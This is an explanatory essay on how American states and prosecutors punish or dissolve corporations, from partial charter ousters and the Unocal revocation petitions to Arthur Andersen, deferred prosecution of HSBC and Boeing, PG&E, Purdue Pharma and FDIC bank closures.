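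States also moved from charters to regulatory commissions and taxes as ways of controlling corporations, according to Lamoreaux and Novak's *Introduction* to a history of American corporations. *Antimonopoly and State Regulation of Corporations* (Lamoreaux 2023) connects some of the new corporate taxes with New Jersey's change of law. The shift was not clearly a loss. The Hedgehog Review (2019) describes the earlier control through charters as patchy, with many exceptions. A commission has inspectors and can order a water company to clean its water, whereas a court hearing a charter case has no inspectors and its main threat is to close the company.

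Hall's examples show how much a modern agency can do without dissolving a company. Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that switched on the full emission controls only during tests, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level on the road. The Federal Trade Commission and the Environmental Protection Agency obtained settlements worth nearly $15 billion. A 2017 court order also required the company to make every reasonable effort to trace affected customers and permanently barred it from deceptive claims. No nineteenth-century attorney general could have obtained as much, and because Volkswagen stayed in business, it could compensate its customers.

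General Motors is a harder case. To save less than a dollar a vehicle, it sold cars with a faulty ignition switch that could cut the power and stop the airbags from opening. At least 124 people died. The Department of Transportation fined the company $35 million for failing to report the defect promptly, and according to Hall, it later paid another fine of $900 million and a settlement of $595 million. Hall counts this as a success for federal enforcement but doubts that fines alone can deter a company of that size. The Ohio court had also doubted in 1900 that fines alone would deter the margarine company, but it could dissolve that company with little inconvenience to customers.

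### Judges who chose a smaller remedy

Even when an attorney general sued, a court might not dissolve the organization. In 1927 Pennsylvania asked its courts to revoke the rights of a baseball club that had charged admission to a Sunday game. The judges agreed that this was illegal and found it "unthinkable" that a state would create organizations to break its own laws, but they let the club survive with a reprimand.

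The partial ousters of two optical companies, in Ohio and Oregon, followed the same pattern. Buhl Optical, a Delaware company, ran optometry businesses throughout Ohio. Ohio treated optometry as a profession that only licensed individuals could practise, so it would not charter a corporation to do so. In 1936 the state's supreme court held that a company from another state could do nothing in Ohio that an Ohio company could not do. The ruling closed one of the loopholes created by looser charters in other states, without expelling Buhl from Ohio.

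Oregon's case concerned a general merchandise company with its executive offices in Utah. Each of its shops employed a registered optometrist and advertised free eye examinations. In 1947 the Oregon Supreme Court ruled that the company was unlawfully practising optometry through its employees, and said the public needed protection from "quacks and charlatans" in that field too. But the statute did not require complete ouster, and the judges thought it was enough to order the company to stop practising optometry.

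These remedies suited the offences because the harm came from one activity and the rest of the business was lawful. They also gave attorneys general less reason to seek revocation of a charter, since a state that expects to end up with an order against one practice can ask for an injunction from the start.

Courts still dissolved companies when the wrongdoing was central to their business. In 1926 Washington's supreme court upheld the dissolution of the American University of Sanipractic, which had fraudulently issued diplomas to unqualified students. Ordering the school to stop selling diplomas would have left little of it worth saving.

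Puerto Rico brought a case against a much more substantial company, the sugar producer Rubert Hermanos. In 1900, and again in 1917, Congress barred agricultural corporations in Puerto Rico from owning or controlling more than 500 acres. In the 1930s Puerto Rico's legislature passed a quo warranto law specifically for breaches of that limit, and the government used it against Rubert Hermanos, which owned 12,188 acres. Puerto Rico's supreme court revoked the company's charter and ordered its immediate dissolution. The US Supreme Court upheld the judgment in full in *Puerto Rico v. Rubert Hermanos, Inc.* (1942).

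Hall stresses that neither court required evidence of harm to any particular person, and he takes the case as a model for modern suits. The suit succeeded because the legislature had already set a numerical limit, which made the violation easy to prove, and had provided the sanction in a law written for the purpose. A narrower order was also less useful here, because the offence was the size of the holding.

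The court ended the sugar company but appointed a receiver to "preserve the enterprise as a going concern" until the final settlement and distribution of the property. Judges could therefore dissolve a working company without shutting the business down immediately, if they had someone competent to run it. Few of the statutes that attorneys general use today give a judge as clear a limit to enforce, and without one, the decision to sue depends on the attorney general's own view of the company.

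### The Unocal petitions

Officials were reluctant to enforce charters long before the terms of charters became loose. According to work by the legal scholar Benjamin Seymour that Hall cites, governors and attorneys general in the early republic often declined to act, sometimes because they feared powerful investors. The campaign against the oil company Unocal in the late 1990s shows a modern refusal in unusual detail.

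In September 1998 a coalition of nearly thirty organizations, including the National Organization for Women and the Rainforest Action Network, asked California's attorney general, Dan Lungren, to seek revocation of the Union Oil Company of California's (Unocal's) charter. Democracy Now!'s *Unocal Petition Creates New Strategy in Addressing Corporate Abuses* presented the petition as a new legal strategy. The National Lawyers Guild, an association of progressive lawyers, supplied the attorneys, and Robert Benson, a professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, led them.

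The petition ran to 127 pages, with nearly 400 references and ten counts. Its charges included:

- decades of environmental destruction, in California and elsewhere;
- unfair treatment of workers and hundreds of violations of workplace-safety law;
- deception of courts, shareholders and the public;
- usurping political power and undermining US foreign policy;
- complicity in human-rights abuses abroad against women, homosexuals, workers, villagers and indigenous peoples.

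The human-rights charges concerned Unocal's dealings with the Taliban in Afghanistan and its conduct in Burma, where the petitioners said it had benefited from forced labour on a gas pipeline. The US Department of Labor had investigated the pipeline and found the reports of forced labour in its early phases credible.

Benson thought Lungren had little choice. Under California's Code of Civil Procedure, the attorney general "must bring the action" whenever he has reason to believe that someone is unlawfully exercising corporate power, or when the governor directs him to. In Benson's view, the petition gave Lungren that reason, but the statute leaves that judgment to the attorney general.

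Lungren, who was then running for governor, rejected the petition quickly. His office sent a four-sentence letter that declined to start proceedings "at this time" and gave no explanation, according to a letter Benson wrote in April 1999 to the new governor and attorney general. The office did invite the coalition to sue as relators, private parties who bring a case in the state's name with the attorney general's permission. The coalition had already ruled this out because its members thought the state should do its own work and they could not afford to fight Unocal in court.

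The coalition could have challenged the refusal in court. In 1972 a California appeals court had rejected the argument that citizens should be able to bring quo warranto suits themselves, partly because they could ask a court to compel the attorney general to act. In the 1972 case, though, the attorney general had explained his refusal at length. Benson cited the case and argued that Lungren had acted politically, but Lungren had by then left office. The coalition filed again in April 1999 with his successor, Bill Lockyer. Nearly 100 others, including 50 law professors, had endorsed the petition by that time.

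Benson reminded Lockyer that other attorneys general had used the power. One of Lockyer's predecessors, Evelle Younger, had used it in the 1970s against a water company accused of supplying contaminated water. New York's attorney general had used it in 1998 to dissolve a tobacco-industry research body, and his successor had campaigned on a promise to revoke charters more often. None of these examples involved a company as large as Unocal.

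The campaign may have had some effect without a lawsuit. After the first filing, Unocal announced that it was withdrawing from its dealings with the Taliban, and the coalition said the press had called the petition a significant factor. But this is the campaigners' own account, and the United States had also fired missiles at Afghanistan in August 1998, which gave investors another reason to leave.

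Lockyer gave his answer in person in 2000, when he argued with about 45 protesters outside Loyola, where he was due to speak. According to CorpWatch's *CA Attorney General Refuses to Revoke Unocal's Charter*, he said his office had no capacity to investigate human-rights offences abroad, and that he had no client in the matter because his clients were state agencies.

One protester replied that the people of California were Lockyer's clients. Benson cited claims by Holocaust victims against foreign banks and insurers as proof that an attorney general could deal with abuses abroad. When the head of the Lawyers Guild's Los Angeles chapter tried to ask how badly a company would have to behave to lose its charter, Lockyer said he had not come to hear a speech and walked off. Later, speaking privately with Benson and some law students, he accepted that his office had the authority to seek revocation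 and said he might consider it in a proper case.

Lockyer's point about capacity was fair for Burma, where a state prosecutor would have struggled to gather evidence against the wishes of a military government. It did not apply to the counts about pollution and workplace safety in California, where agencies already held records of the violations. His point about clients was weaker, since the quo warranto statute allows the attorney general to act on a private person's complaint and the suit is in the name of the people. Neither of his reported reasons concerned Unocal's employees or customers, and he rejected the petition before he had to consider what would happen to them.

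### Arguments over reviving the power

Lawyers have called for more charter revocation since at least the 1920s. The modern campaign owes much to Thomas Linzey. In 1995 he proposed a way for private citizens to seek revocation over environmental violations, and in 1997 he argued for using revocation in Pennsylvania and Delaware. Hall groups him with writers who think regulation has failed to control corporate harm.

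Hall also argues on practical grounds that charter suits can deal with harm that is too widely spread for private lawsuits. In the 1970s Allied Chemical contaminated Virginia's James River and the Chesapeake Bay with the pesticide Kepone. A federal court later dismissed the claims of businesses that had bought and marketed seafood from fishermen, because their losses were too indirect. In a quo warranto case the state sues over the injury to the public, so nobody has to show a direct loss.

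The other argument is that companies can reduce the effect of fines. A court ordered Allied to pay more than $15 million, then gave it credit for $8 million it had put into a charitable foundation. According to Hall, the company saved about $4 million in tax on the donation. Companies can't reduce the effect of revocation in the same way, though owners who can reincorporate elsewhere also avoid much of it.

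Hall's newest argument is less convincing. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court ended the rule that judges should accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Hall infers that the justices want to return power to the states and would now favor quo warranto suits. But states could already bring these suits under the old rule, and that rule was not why Lungren and Lockyer refused to sue Unocal. *Loper Bright* may weaken some federal regulation and leave more for the states to do, but it does not make attorneys general more willing to act.

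The model law from Free Speech For People would let citizens and shareholders bypass the attorney general and sue if they alleged that a corporation had committed three different felonies within ten years. The court's powers and procedures would stay the same. The threshold would screen out petitions based on political dislike, which answers one of the main objections to private suits. But Unocal's opponents turned down an offer to let them sue as relators, partly because they lacked money, and the model law would leave future coalitions with the same problem. It would also do little about the largest companies unless Delaware adopted it.

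Seymour's *Corporate Purpose and the Separation of Powers* (2021) argues against reviving charter revocation. According to Hall, Seymour argues that officials and judges used charter suits opportunistically, which substantially reduced the market value of the country's largest companies. Dissolutions sometimes left "closed factories and terminated employees", and investors hesitated to restart the businesses. Seymour thinks modern corporate law ended these abuses. Delaware, for example, forbids special charters, requires a supermajority to change its corporate statutes and lets founders define a company's powers. Seymour credits the resulting balance with supporting American economic growth ever since.

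The worry about opportunism has good historical support, including Charles II's action against London and the complaints of party politics in the trust suits. Broad grounds such as "abuse" of corporate powers would make selective prosecution even easier.

Seymour's economic evidence is harder to accept. Hall's summary of it gives no count of factories or jobs, and the sugar case is evidence against his claim, because North River's refinery had closed on the trust's own orders before the state dissolved the company. Seymour also notes that sugar companies re-formed under New Jersey charters. If owners can easily start again, dissolution eliminates few jobs but also achieves little. It does serious economic damage only when they cannot, so the objections that dissolution harms the economy and that it achieves little do not apply with full force to the same company.

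The fall in market value does not by itself show that the suits damaged the economy. Shares in a monopoly are valuable partly because its customers pay too much, so a successful suit against one should lower its share price. Seymour would need evidence that output fell, or that investors also marked down companies that had broken no rules.

Supporters of reviving charter revocation can be too quick to dismiss the harm it would cause. Salon's *Bring back the corporate death penalty* (2026) calls concern for employees and the wider economy an excuse that defenders of big companies make. It also quotes John Hulpke, a management scholar who wants to keep the option open but admitted in 2017 that it would come "with collateral damage". Prosecutors' fear of mass job losses comes from a more recent event than the trust cases, the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002.

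## Arthur Andersen and the turn to settlements, 2002–2026

Arthur Andersen gave up auditing in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice. Although nobody had sued to dissolve the firm, its collapse became the standard warning against punishing a large organization too hard, and lawyers still cite it when they ask prosecutors to spare a company for the sake of its workers and customers.

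### The charge against Andersen

Andersen was one of the five big American accounting firms. Its most important work was auditing, checking companies' accounts and certifying them to investors. Its largest American client was the energy trader Enron, which it billed about $58 million in 2000. In October 2001, after Enron announced heavy losses, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, asked Enron for documents.

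The Department of Justice's *Arthur Anderson LLP v. United States*, a brief from the later appeal, describes what Andersen did next. The firm had a widely ignored policy of destroying drafts and notes once an audit was finished. From 10 October, a partner and an in-house lawyer urged the Enron staff to follow it, although the policy forbade destroying documents when someone threatened to sue. Employees shredded paper in bulk and deleted tens of thousands of emails and other files. They stopped on 9 November, the day after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena.

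A federal grand jury indicted Arthur Andersen as a firm on one count in March 2002. Brickey (2003) argues in *Andersen's Fall from Grace* that milder measures had already failed. In June 2001 Andersen had settled SEC fraud charges over its audits of Waste Management by paying $7 million and accepting a permanent injunction against further violations. By then it had promoted one of the partners the SEC suspended in that case to a job that included protecting the firm from lawsuits. He also wrote the firm's policy on destroying documents.

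Prosecutors had spared Andersen once before, in 1996, when it settled federal fraud charges over its work for a Connecticut property company. The settlement was a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends charges while a company pays and reforms. The acting US attorney agreed to it partly because a prosecution would hurt innocent employees. Andersen had destroyed documents in that case as well.

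### Why the talks failed

The Justice Department first wanted Andersen to plead guilty. But under an SEC rule, a conviction would disqualify the firm from auditing public companies unless the SEC granted a waiver. The SEC would not promise one, and the department's deadline passed.

Andersen proposed a second deferred prosecution agreement, with an outside monitor and sweeping reforms. According to Brickey, Andersen and the Justice Department disagreed mainly about whether the firm would have to admit wrongdoing and how long the threat of prosecution would last. The department wanted it to last three years. Andersen also worried that state regulators would revoke its licences, and a partnership of that size found it hard to make decisions quickly. In late April Andersen offered to admit that some employees had done wrong, but the department refused.

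Samuel Buell, one of the three lawyers who tried the case, remembers the talks differently. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability* quotes his 2016 book on business crime, where he writes that the department offered Andersen a deferred prosecution agreement before and after the indictment. Andersen refused each time, insisting that the department clear the firm. The two accounts differ on who wanted a deal more, but in both, Andersen could probably have avoided a trial by accepting responsibility as a firm.

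Andersen also reportedly suggested turning its Houston office into a separate entity that prosecutors could charge alone, but the department refused. A company with subsidiaries can do this more easily. *Criminal Subsidiaries* (Jennings, 2024) describes settlements in which a subsidiary pleads guilty so that its parent avoids a conviction and keeps its right to work in its industry or bid for contracts. Andersen's American business was a single partnership, so it had no subsidiary to offer.

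### How a conviction closed the firm

In October 2002 the judge gave Andersen the maximum sentence, a $500,000 fine and five years' probation. The fine was about 0.01 percent of the $4.3 billion in revenue that the firm's North American business had earned the year before.

The conviction damaged Andersen through the rules and decisions of regulators, clients and partners. Andersen acknowledged, in a statement reported in Accountancy Age's *Andersen admits end of audit practice*, that a judgment of conviction would be grounds for automatic suspension from practice before the SEC. State regulators could also revoke its licences. Public companies need audited accounts every year, so a client that expected Andersen to lose its licence had to find another auditor before that happened. Partners who could take clients with them had the same reason to leave early.

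The SEC tried to protect Andersen's clients. On the day the Justice Department unsealed the indictment, the SEC (2002) announced that it would keep accepting Andersen's audits as long as the firm could vouch for their quality. Companies that lost their auditor partway through an audit could file unaudited accounts on time and generally had 60 days to replace them with audited ones. A reporter at the Justice Department that day said about 2,300 public companies used Andersen.

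The jury convicted Andersen on 15 June. Andersen then told the SEC (2002) that it would stop practising before the commission by 31 August, and it gave up its licences in all 50 states by the same date. The Los Angeles Times' *Andersen Says Goodbye to Accounting* reported that Andersen's American staff had fallen from 26,000 to under 3,000, and that its lawyer expected only 16 of its 1,700 American partners to remain by October.

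Even so, Andersen told the court in August that it "has not adopted any plan of dissolution". It still owned a training campus in Illinois, which it planned to rent out, and had dozens of lawsuits to defend. Andersen had lost its business but kept its legal existence, the reverse of what happened to the sugar trust in New York.

Fewer people ended up without work than the drop in staff suggests. The rival firm Deloitte & Touche took on 2,000 of the departing staff in one deal. Clients had a reason to follow their old audit team, because switching to a new one could double the first year's cost, and rivals paid an average of more than $100,000 for each partner who joined them. The editor of an accounting newsletter told the newspaper that the move from five big firms to four "actually has not been chaotic". Support staff, who had no clients to bring with them, probably did worse than partners.

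On 31 May 2005 the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. The trial judge had told jurors that they could convict even if Andersen "honestly and sincerely believed" it was acting lawfully. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Jury Instructions* (2005), the Court held that the crime required people to know they were doing wrong, and required a link between the destruction of documents and a particular official proceeding. The Court reversed on narrow grounds and left open a new trial, rather than finding Andersen innocent (Oldham, *Supreme Court Overturns Arthur Andersen Conviction*, 2005).

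The government never held a retrial. Andersen's lawyer had conceded in 2002 that winning the appeal would not restore the firm. An appeal court can cancel a fine, but it could not bring back Andersen's clients. This is a real objection to closing an organization through the side effects of a conviction, because the organization may be gone years before the courts decide whether the conviction was sound.

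### Whether the indictment destroyed Andersen

Andersen's lawyers called the indictment a death sentence, but Brickey thinks the firm had brought itself down. Before the indictment, it was already preparing to lose up to a quarter of its American revenue, and some clients had left in January, when it disclosed the shredding. It had agreed to pay $110 million over its audits of Sunbeam and soon agreed to pay $217 million over its audits of a bankrupt Baptist foundation, and many suits were still pending. Ten days after the verdict, another client, the telephone company WorldCom, disclosed a $3.8 billion accounting fraud.

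With that record, Andersen might well have failed without an indictment, though probably more slowly. A deferred prosecution agreement that the SEC and the states accepted might have let it survive as a smaller firm.

Buell also thinks auditors were unusually easy to destroy, because their business depends on a reputation for honesty, which a conviction for obstructing justice damages. He points out that BP and the German engineering company Siemens survived convictions. But prosecutors chose to have Siemens plead guilty to accounting offences rather than bribery, which helped it stay eligible for government contracts.

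Reporters at the Department of Justice's *News Conference* (2002) on the indictment pressed Deputy Attorney General Larry Thompson on whether the department had considered the consequences. He cited the seriousness of the offence, the firm's history, the spread of the wrongdoing and the need to deter others, but did not mention employees or clients. When a reporter asked whether destroying the firm would be appropriate, he replied that it would be unfortunate if anyone could claim to be "too big or too important" to indict.

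### From collateral consequences to deferred prosecution

In 1999 Eric Holder, then deputy attorney general, had already told prosecutors deciding whether to charge a corporation to consider collateral consequences, including disproportionate harm to shareholders and employees who had done nothing wrong. The judge in Minnesota's machinery case had raised a similar worry more than a century earlier. After Andersen, prosecutors gave collateral consequences much more weight.

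The department later revised its manual with Andersen in mind. According to the version quoted by NBC New York, prosecutors could consider an agreement with conditions instead if a conviction would seriously harm innocent people. But "the mere existence" of such harm was not enough to rule out prosecution, and the case for prosecuting was stronger if the misconduct was widespread. Nearly every large company has employees and shareholders who would suffer from a conviction, so if any such harm had ruled out prosecution, almost no large company could have been prosecuted.

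A deferred prosecution agreement usually works in this order:

1. Prosecutors file a criminal charge in court but agree not to pursue it for a fixed period, often about three years.
2. The company accepts a written statement of what it did. It pays a penalty and promises reforms, sometimes under an outside monitor.
3. If it keeps its promises, prosecutors ask the court to dismiss the charge, and the company has no conviction.
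4. If it breaks them, prosecutors can go ahead, using the company's own admissions as evidence.

In a non-prosecution agreement, prosecutors do not file a charge. Under either this or a deferred prosecution agreement, rules that apply only to convicted companies do not take effect, but regulators can still act on what the company has admitted. *Does Conviction Matter?*, a chapter in a handbook on corporate crime, considers this an advantage because many agencies can exclude a company under a deferred prosecution agreement when that would protect the public and leave it alone when it would not. With that choice, the SEC might have let a reformed Andersen stay in business.

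The threat at the fourth step works only if the company believes prosecutors would carry it out. Prosecutors who settled because they thought a conviction would do intolerable damage will usually still think so when the company breaks its promises.

### HSBC and the fear for the financial system

In December 2012 the bank HSBC admitted breaking American anti-money-laundering and sanctions laws. It entered a five-year deferred prosecution agreement and paid about $1.92 billion. The Justice Department called the violations "blatant" in its press release, but no court convicted the bank.

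A conviction might have put HSBC's American charter at risk. Under a 1992 law, if a national bank is convicted of money laundering, the federal regulator must start proceedings that can end its charter. For some lesser offences, including breaches of record-keeping rules, the regulator can choose whether to do so. Bank resolution, the procedure for closing a failing bank while its essential services continue, was of little help because HSBC was not failing.

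The fullest official record of the decision is *Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee that draws on internal Treasury records. It found that the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended prosecution. Senior officials, including Holder, by then attorney general, overruled the section because they feared serious consequences for the financial system.

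British officials had lobbied against a prosecution. The chancellor of the exchequer, George Osborne, wrote to the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the US treasury secretary in September 2012. *United States* (2016), by the investigative journalism network OCCRP, reports that British officials warned of a "financial calamity". The staff report concludes that the British financial regulator's involvement appears to have influenced the decision.

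Republican staff wrote the report about a Democratic administration in an election year, and the committee never formally adopted it. The Justice Department did not hand over its records, so the evidence about what its leaders thought comes from another department's files. Still, officials following the case wrote those files at the time, which makes the files better evidence than anything the participants said publicly afterwards.

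Holder's public statements were less clear. In March 2013 Senator Charles Grassley asked him about a "too big to jail" mentality and cited HSBC. According to American Banker's *Transcript*, Holder answered that some institutions had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because a charge could harm the national or even the world economy. He said twice that he was not talking about HSBC. Breslow (2013) reported in *Eric Holder Backtracks Remarks on Too Big to Jail* that two months later he told Congress that no bank was above the law. The staff report accuses him of misleading Congress about why the department had not prosecuted.

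The danger was harder to judge in HSBC's case than in Andersen's. Andersen's rivals hired its auditors and took over its clients within months. But nobody could say with confidence what would happen if a global bank lost its American charter, or even whether the regulator would revoke it, and officials were reluctant to find out. The agreement ended in December 2017 and prosecutors had the charges dismissed, so nobody learned whether the fear was justified.

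### Markoff's test of the fear

*Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (Markoff, 2012) was the first systematic study of what happened to companies after a conviction. Markoff used a database of convicted organizations compiled by the law professor Brandon Garrett to find publicly traded companies convicted from 2001 to 2010, then traced what became of them.

Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives the figures from Markoff's draft. Of 51 convicted companies, 36 were still in business and listed on the same stock exchange, and had not merged or changed their names. Another 11 had merged or been bought on favourable terms that did not suggest failure. The other four had failed, but Markoff judged that none did so because of its conviction. Andersen was not among the 51 because it was a partnership with no publicly traded shares.

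The study is good evidence against the claim that any conviction is likely to put a company out of business. It also weakens the argument that prosecutors need deferred prosecution to impose reforms, since many of the guilty pleas came with compliance programmes too. Markoff concluded that the Justice Department should prosecute more companies and keep deferred prosecution for extraordinary cases.

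The way prosecutors chose which companies to convict weakens this evidence. Throughout those years they were supposed to consider whether a conviction would cause disproportionate harm, and they could offer a settlement to any company that looked fragile. If they judged fairly well, the companies they convicted were the ones most likely to survive, so those companies' survival doesn't show that conviction would be safe for the rest. Settlements in which only a subsidiary is convicted add to the problem, because a parent that would lose its licence can avoid conviction.

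The sample is also small. Even if prosecutors had picked the 51 companies at random, zero failures would be statistically compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6%. A prosecutor might accept that risk for an ordinary manufacturer, but even a much lower risk could seem too high for a bank that thousands of other institutions depend on.

None of this proves that the fragile companies would have failed. Prosecutors may have overestimated the danger, partly because the companies' lawyers had an incentive to exaggerate it. The study cannot show whether a conviction would have caused companies like HSBC to fail, because they were not convicted.

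Markoff's "core business" criterion partly answers the objection. He proposes that prosecutors use deferred prosecution only if a conviction would threaten a company's main business. Andersen's main business was auditing, and a conviction took away its right to audit public companies. A drug maker that sells mostly to government health programmes could be in similar danger if a conviction excluded it from them. A retailer convicted of dumping chemicals could still sell groceries, so it would not qualify for deferral.

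The criterion is useful because prosecutors can check written rules to see which licences the company holds, who can revoke them and whether a conviction forces revocation. But it would most strongly protect companies that depend on a public licence, such as banks and auditors, which the state licenses because their misconduct can do unusual harm. It also measures only the danger to the company. A court could convict a company whose core business was safe and still have no realistic way to close it.

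### Companies that stay open after repeated offences

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies gas and electricity to about 16 million people in California. It has 91 felony convictions, according to Virginia Law Weekly's *The Uncertain Future of the Corporate Death Penalty*. Six followed a 2010 gas explosion in San Bruno that killed eight people. After its equipment started the 2018 Camp Fire, PG&E pleaded guilty in 2020 to the other 85, including 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

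The convictions did not drive PG&E's customers away, because most of them had no other company's wires or pipes to switch to. The fines were only a few million dollars. PG&E went bankrupt in 2019 because of the compensation it expected to owe for wildfires, not the convictions, and it kept the power on throughout. A federal judge supervised it on probation for five years. When the probation ended in January 2022, he wrote that the company remained "a continuing menace to California" and counted at least 31 wildfires it had started during probation, which killed 113 people.

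Some Californians called for the state to dissolve the company. A student article discussed in the *Law Weekly* raises the question of whether dissolution could be unconstitutional as cruel and unusual punishment, since it also punishes employees and shareholders. The answer may depend on whether judges treat a corporation as a creation of the state or as the group of people behind it. The practical obstacle was that someone had to keep the network running without interruption.

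In 2020 California's utilities commission set out six steps of increasing supervision for PG&E, the last of which could take away its licence to operate. The legislature passed a law allowing a new non-profit company, Golden State Energy, to take over the network. The commission put PG&E on the first step in 2021 because it had neglected to clear trees near its most dangerous power lines, and released it from the process in 2022. Golden State Energy existed only in statute, with no staff or operating record, so an official who revoked PG&E's licence would have been taking a large risk.

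A second settlement with Boeing was harder to justify because the first had ended badly. In January 2021, Boeing entered a deferred prosecution agreement over statements its employees had made to the aviation regulator about the 737 MAX. Two of the planes had crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines. In January 2024, two days before the agreement expired, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The Justice Department decided that Boeing had failed to set up the effective anti-fraud programme it had promised.

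The department then demanded a guilty plea, which critics of deferred prosecution say it never does. Boeing, a major defence contractor, agreed to one in July 2024, although a conviction could have endangered its contracts. A federal judge in Texas, Reed O'Connor, rejected the deal that December, partly because of how the department would choose the company's monitor. In May 2025, under a new administration, the department settled for a non-prosecution agreement worth about $1.1 billion. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November. He doubted that the agreement served the public interest but held that he had no power to refuse the dismissal on that ground.

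Fear for the economy only partly explains this outcome, since prosecutors had been ready to seek a conviction of Boeing a year earlier. Policy had also changed. In May 2025 the department's Criminal Division announced that it would decline to prosecute companies that reported their own crimes, cooperated fully and put things right, unless there were aggravating circumstances. The policy rewards good behaviour after an offence and applies to companies of all sizes. It also makes convictions rarer, so fewer cases could show whether large companies survive them.

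### Replacing Purdue Pharma

Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, came closer to being shut down for the harm it had done. In 2007 an affiliate, Purdue Frederick, pleaded guilty to misleading doctors and patients about how addictive the drug was. Purdue Pharma itself avoided conviction and kept selling OxyContin. In 2020, after thousands of lawsuits had driven it into bankruptcy, the company pleaded guilty to three federal felonies.

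The Justice Department offered to forgo most of a $2 billion forfeiture if Purdue Pharma became a company run for the public's benefit and used its profits to repair the damage from opioids. It did not ask for the factories to close. Some patients needed the medicines, and the states and families suing Purdue would recover more from a working business than from the sale of its equipment.

The plan took years because the Sackler family, who owned Purdue, wanted protection from lawsuits in return for their money. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that a bankruptcy court could not give them that protection without the consent of the people suing. In November 2025 a bankruptcy judge approved a new $7.4 billion settlement, with most of the money coming from the Sacklers. The settlement transfers the business to a new company, Knoa Pharma, which the Sacklers own no part of and which faces limits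 on how it can market opioids.

Unlike the sugar refiners' reincorporation in New Jersey, the Purdue plan removes the owners and restricts the conduct that caused the harm, while keeping the factories and medicines. The plan was possible because Purdue was bankrupt, which gave a court control of its assets and gave its creditors a reason to agree on a successor. Prosecutors had no comparable way to take over a solvent company such as HSBC or Boeing.

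## Why failed banks and small companies are closed routinely

On the evening of Friday 27 November 2026, a federal regulator closed United Fidelity Bank, an Indiana lender with $5.9 billion in assets. By the next morning, its 22 branches carried the name of their buyer, First Citizens, according to *A $5.9 Billion Bank Failed on Black Friday* (Ehsan, 2026). It was the seventh American bank failure of the year, according to *Federal regulators close United Fidelity in biggest U.S. bank closure since 2024* (Duster, 2026).

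American officials would not risk a criminal conviction of HSBC, but regulators close smaller banks in most years with little controversy. Governments also close many small companies, some for fraud and many more for failing to file required paperwork.

### How regulators close a bank

Roughly 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933. Their depositors didn't know how much money they would get back until a receiver had sold the assets. In 1933 Congress created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which has insured deposits since January 1934. It now normally covers up to $250,000 for each depositor at each bank, and banks pay premiums into the insurance fund.

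A closure today usually goes like this:

1. The bank runs out of capital, the cushion that its owners would keep after it paid its debts. Under a 1991 law, once capital falls to 2% of assets, the regulator must normally put the bank into receivership within 90 days. It can act sooner if the bank is unsafe or unlikely to be able to pay its depositors.
2. The FDIC quietly invites other banks to bid. It must normally choose whichever option costs the insurance fund least.
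3. The authority that chartered the bank closes it, usually on a Friday evening, and appoints the FDIC as receiver.
4. The winning bidder takes over the deposits and some or all of the assets that same evening.
5. The branches reopen under the buyer's name, often by the next business day.
6. The FDIC sells whatever is left and pays creditors. Shareholders usually get nothing.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks, closed United Fidelity on the broader grounds, finding it in an "unsafe or unsound condition to transact business" (Percival, 2026, *United Fidelity Shut In Biggest Bank Failure in Years*). First Citizens took on about $4.5 billion of the bank's $5.4 billion in deposits, excluding certain deposits placed by outside brokers and some other accounts. It bought the assets at a $2.6 billion discount, and the FDIC expects the failure to cost its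 fund $1.83 billion.

Most customers didn't have to do anything. *United Fidelity Bank Collapse* (Cameron, 2026) reports that online banking, direct deposits and credit lines continued as before. First Citizens put off moving the accounts to its own computer systems.

The FDIC can usually find a buyer because banks' accounts are much alike and the country has more than 4,300 insured banks. United Fidelity had itself been a buyer, taking over the deposits of a failed Illinois bank in 2017 (FDIC, *United Fidelity Bank, fsb, Evansville, Indiana, Assumes All of the Deposits*) and a failed Florida bank in 2020.

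In its early years, the FDIC relied less on buyers. From 1934 to 1939 it settled about two thirds of failures by paying depositors their insured money, according to the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED series *Failures and Assistance Transactions of all Institutions by Transaction Type* (2026). Those depositors then had to find another bank. The current FDIC chair, Travis Hill, has made fast sales a priority, as American Banker's *Georgia lender's demise marks second bank fails this year* reports.

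A buyer sometimes takes only part of a failed bank. When Georgia's banking department closed a bank in LaGrange in May 2026, another bank took substantially all of the insured deposits, according to Orrick's *FDIC oversees deposit transfer after Georgia regulator takes possession of state-chartered bank* (2026). Anyone with more than the insured amount had to claim the rest from the receiver. In July, regulators closed the smallest standalone bank in the country, which had $3.73 million in assets. Orrick's *OCC shutters and places ‘smallest standalone bank’ in the US* (2026) reports that the bank's only branch closed permanently, but its depositors automatically became customers of another Indiana bank.

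### How often banks fail

| Period | Failures | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1934–1942 | 390 | 43 |
| 1943–1981 | 187 | 5 |
| 1982–1993 | 2,308 | 192 |
| 1994–2007 | 73 | 5 |
| 2008–2014 | 507 | 72 |
| 2015–2025 | 38 | 3 |
| 2026, to 28 November | 7 | – |

These FDIC counts total about 3,500 closures since deposit insurance began. The counts up to 2007 come from FRED's *Failures of all Institutions for the United States and Other Areas* (2026), and those for 2008 to 2025 come from the FDIC's *Statistics At A Glance*.

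Most of the banks were small. The two that failed in 2025 had $109 million in assets between them. According to Dodd Frank Update's *FDIC reports fourth bank failure this year, second in July* (2026), the first four failures of 2026 cost the insurance fund about $124 million in total. That is less than a tenth of the expected cost of United Fidelity.

Closures continued even when the FDIC was short of money. At the end of 2009 its fund was $20.9 billion in deficit, but regulators still closed 157 banks the next year. The FDIC raised cash by making banks pay three years of premiums in advance.

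The peak around 1989 resulted partly from earlier delay. During the 1980s regulators let many insolvent savings and loan associations (which mostly made home loans) stay open, partly because the fund that insured them could not afford to pay their depositors. Many of these associations took bigger risks and lost more. Congress wrote the 1991 rule on capital to prevent regulators from delaying again.

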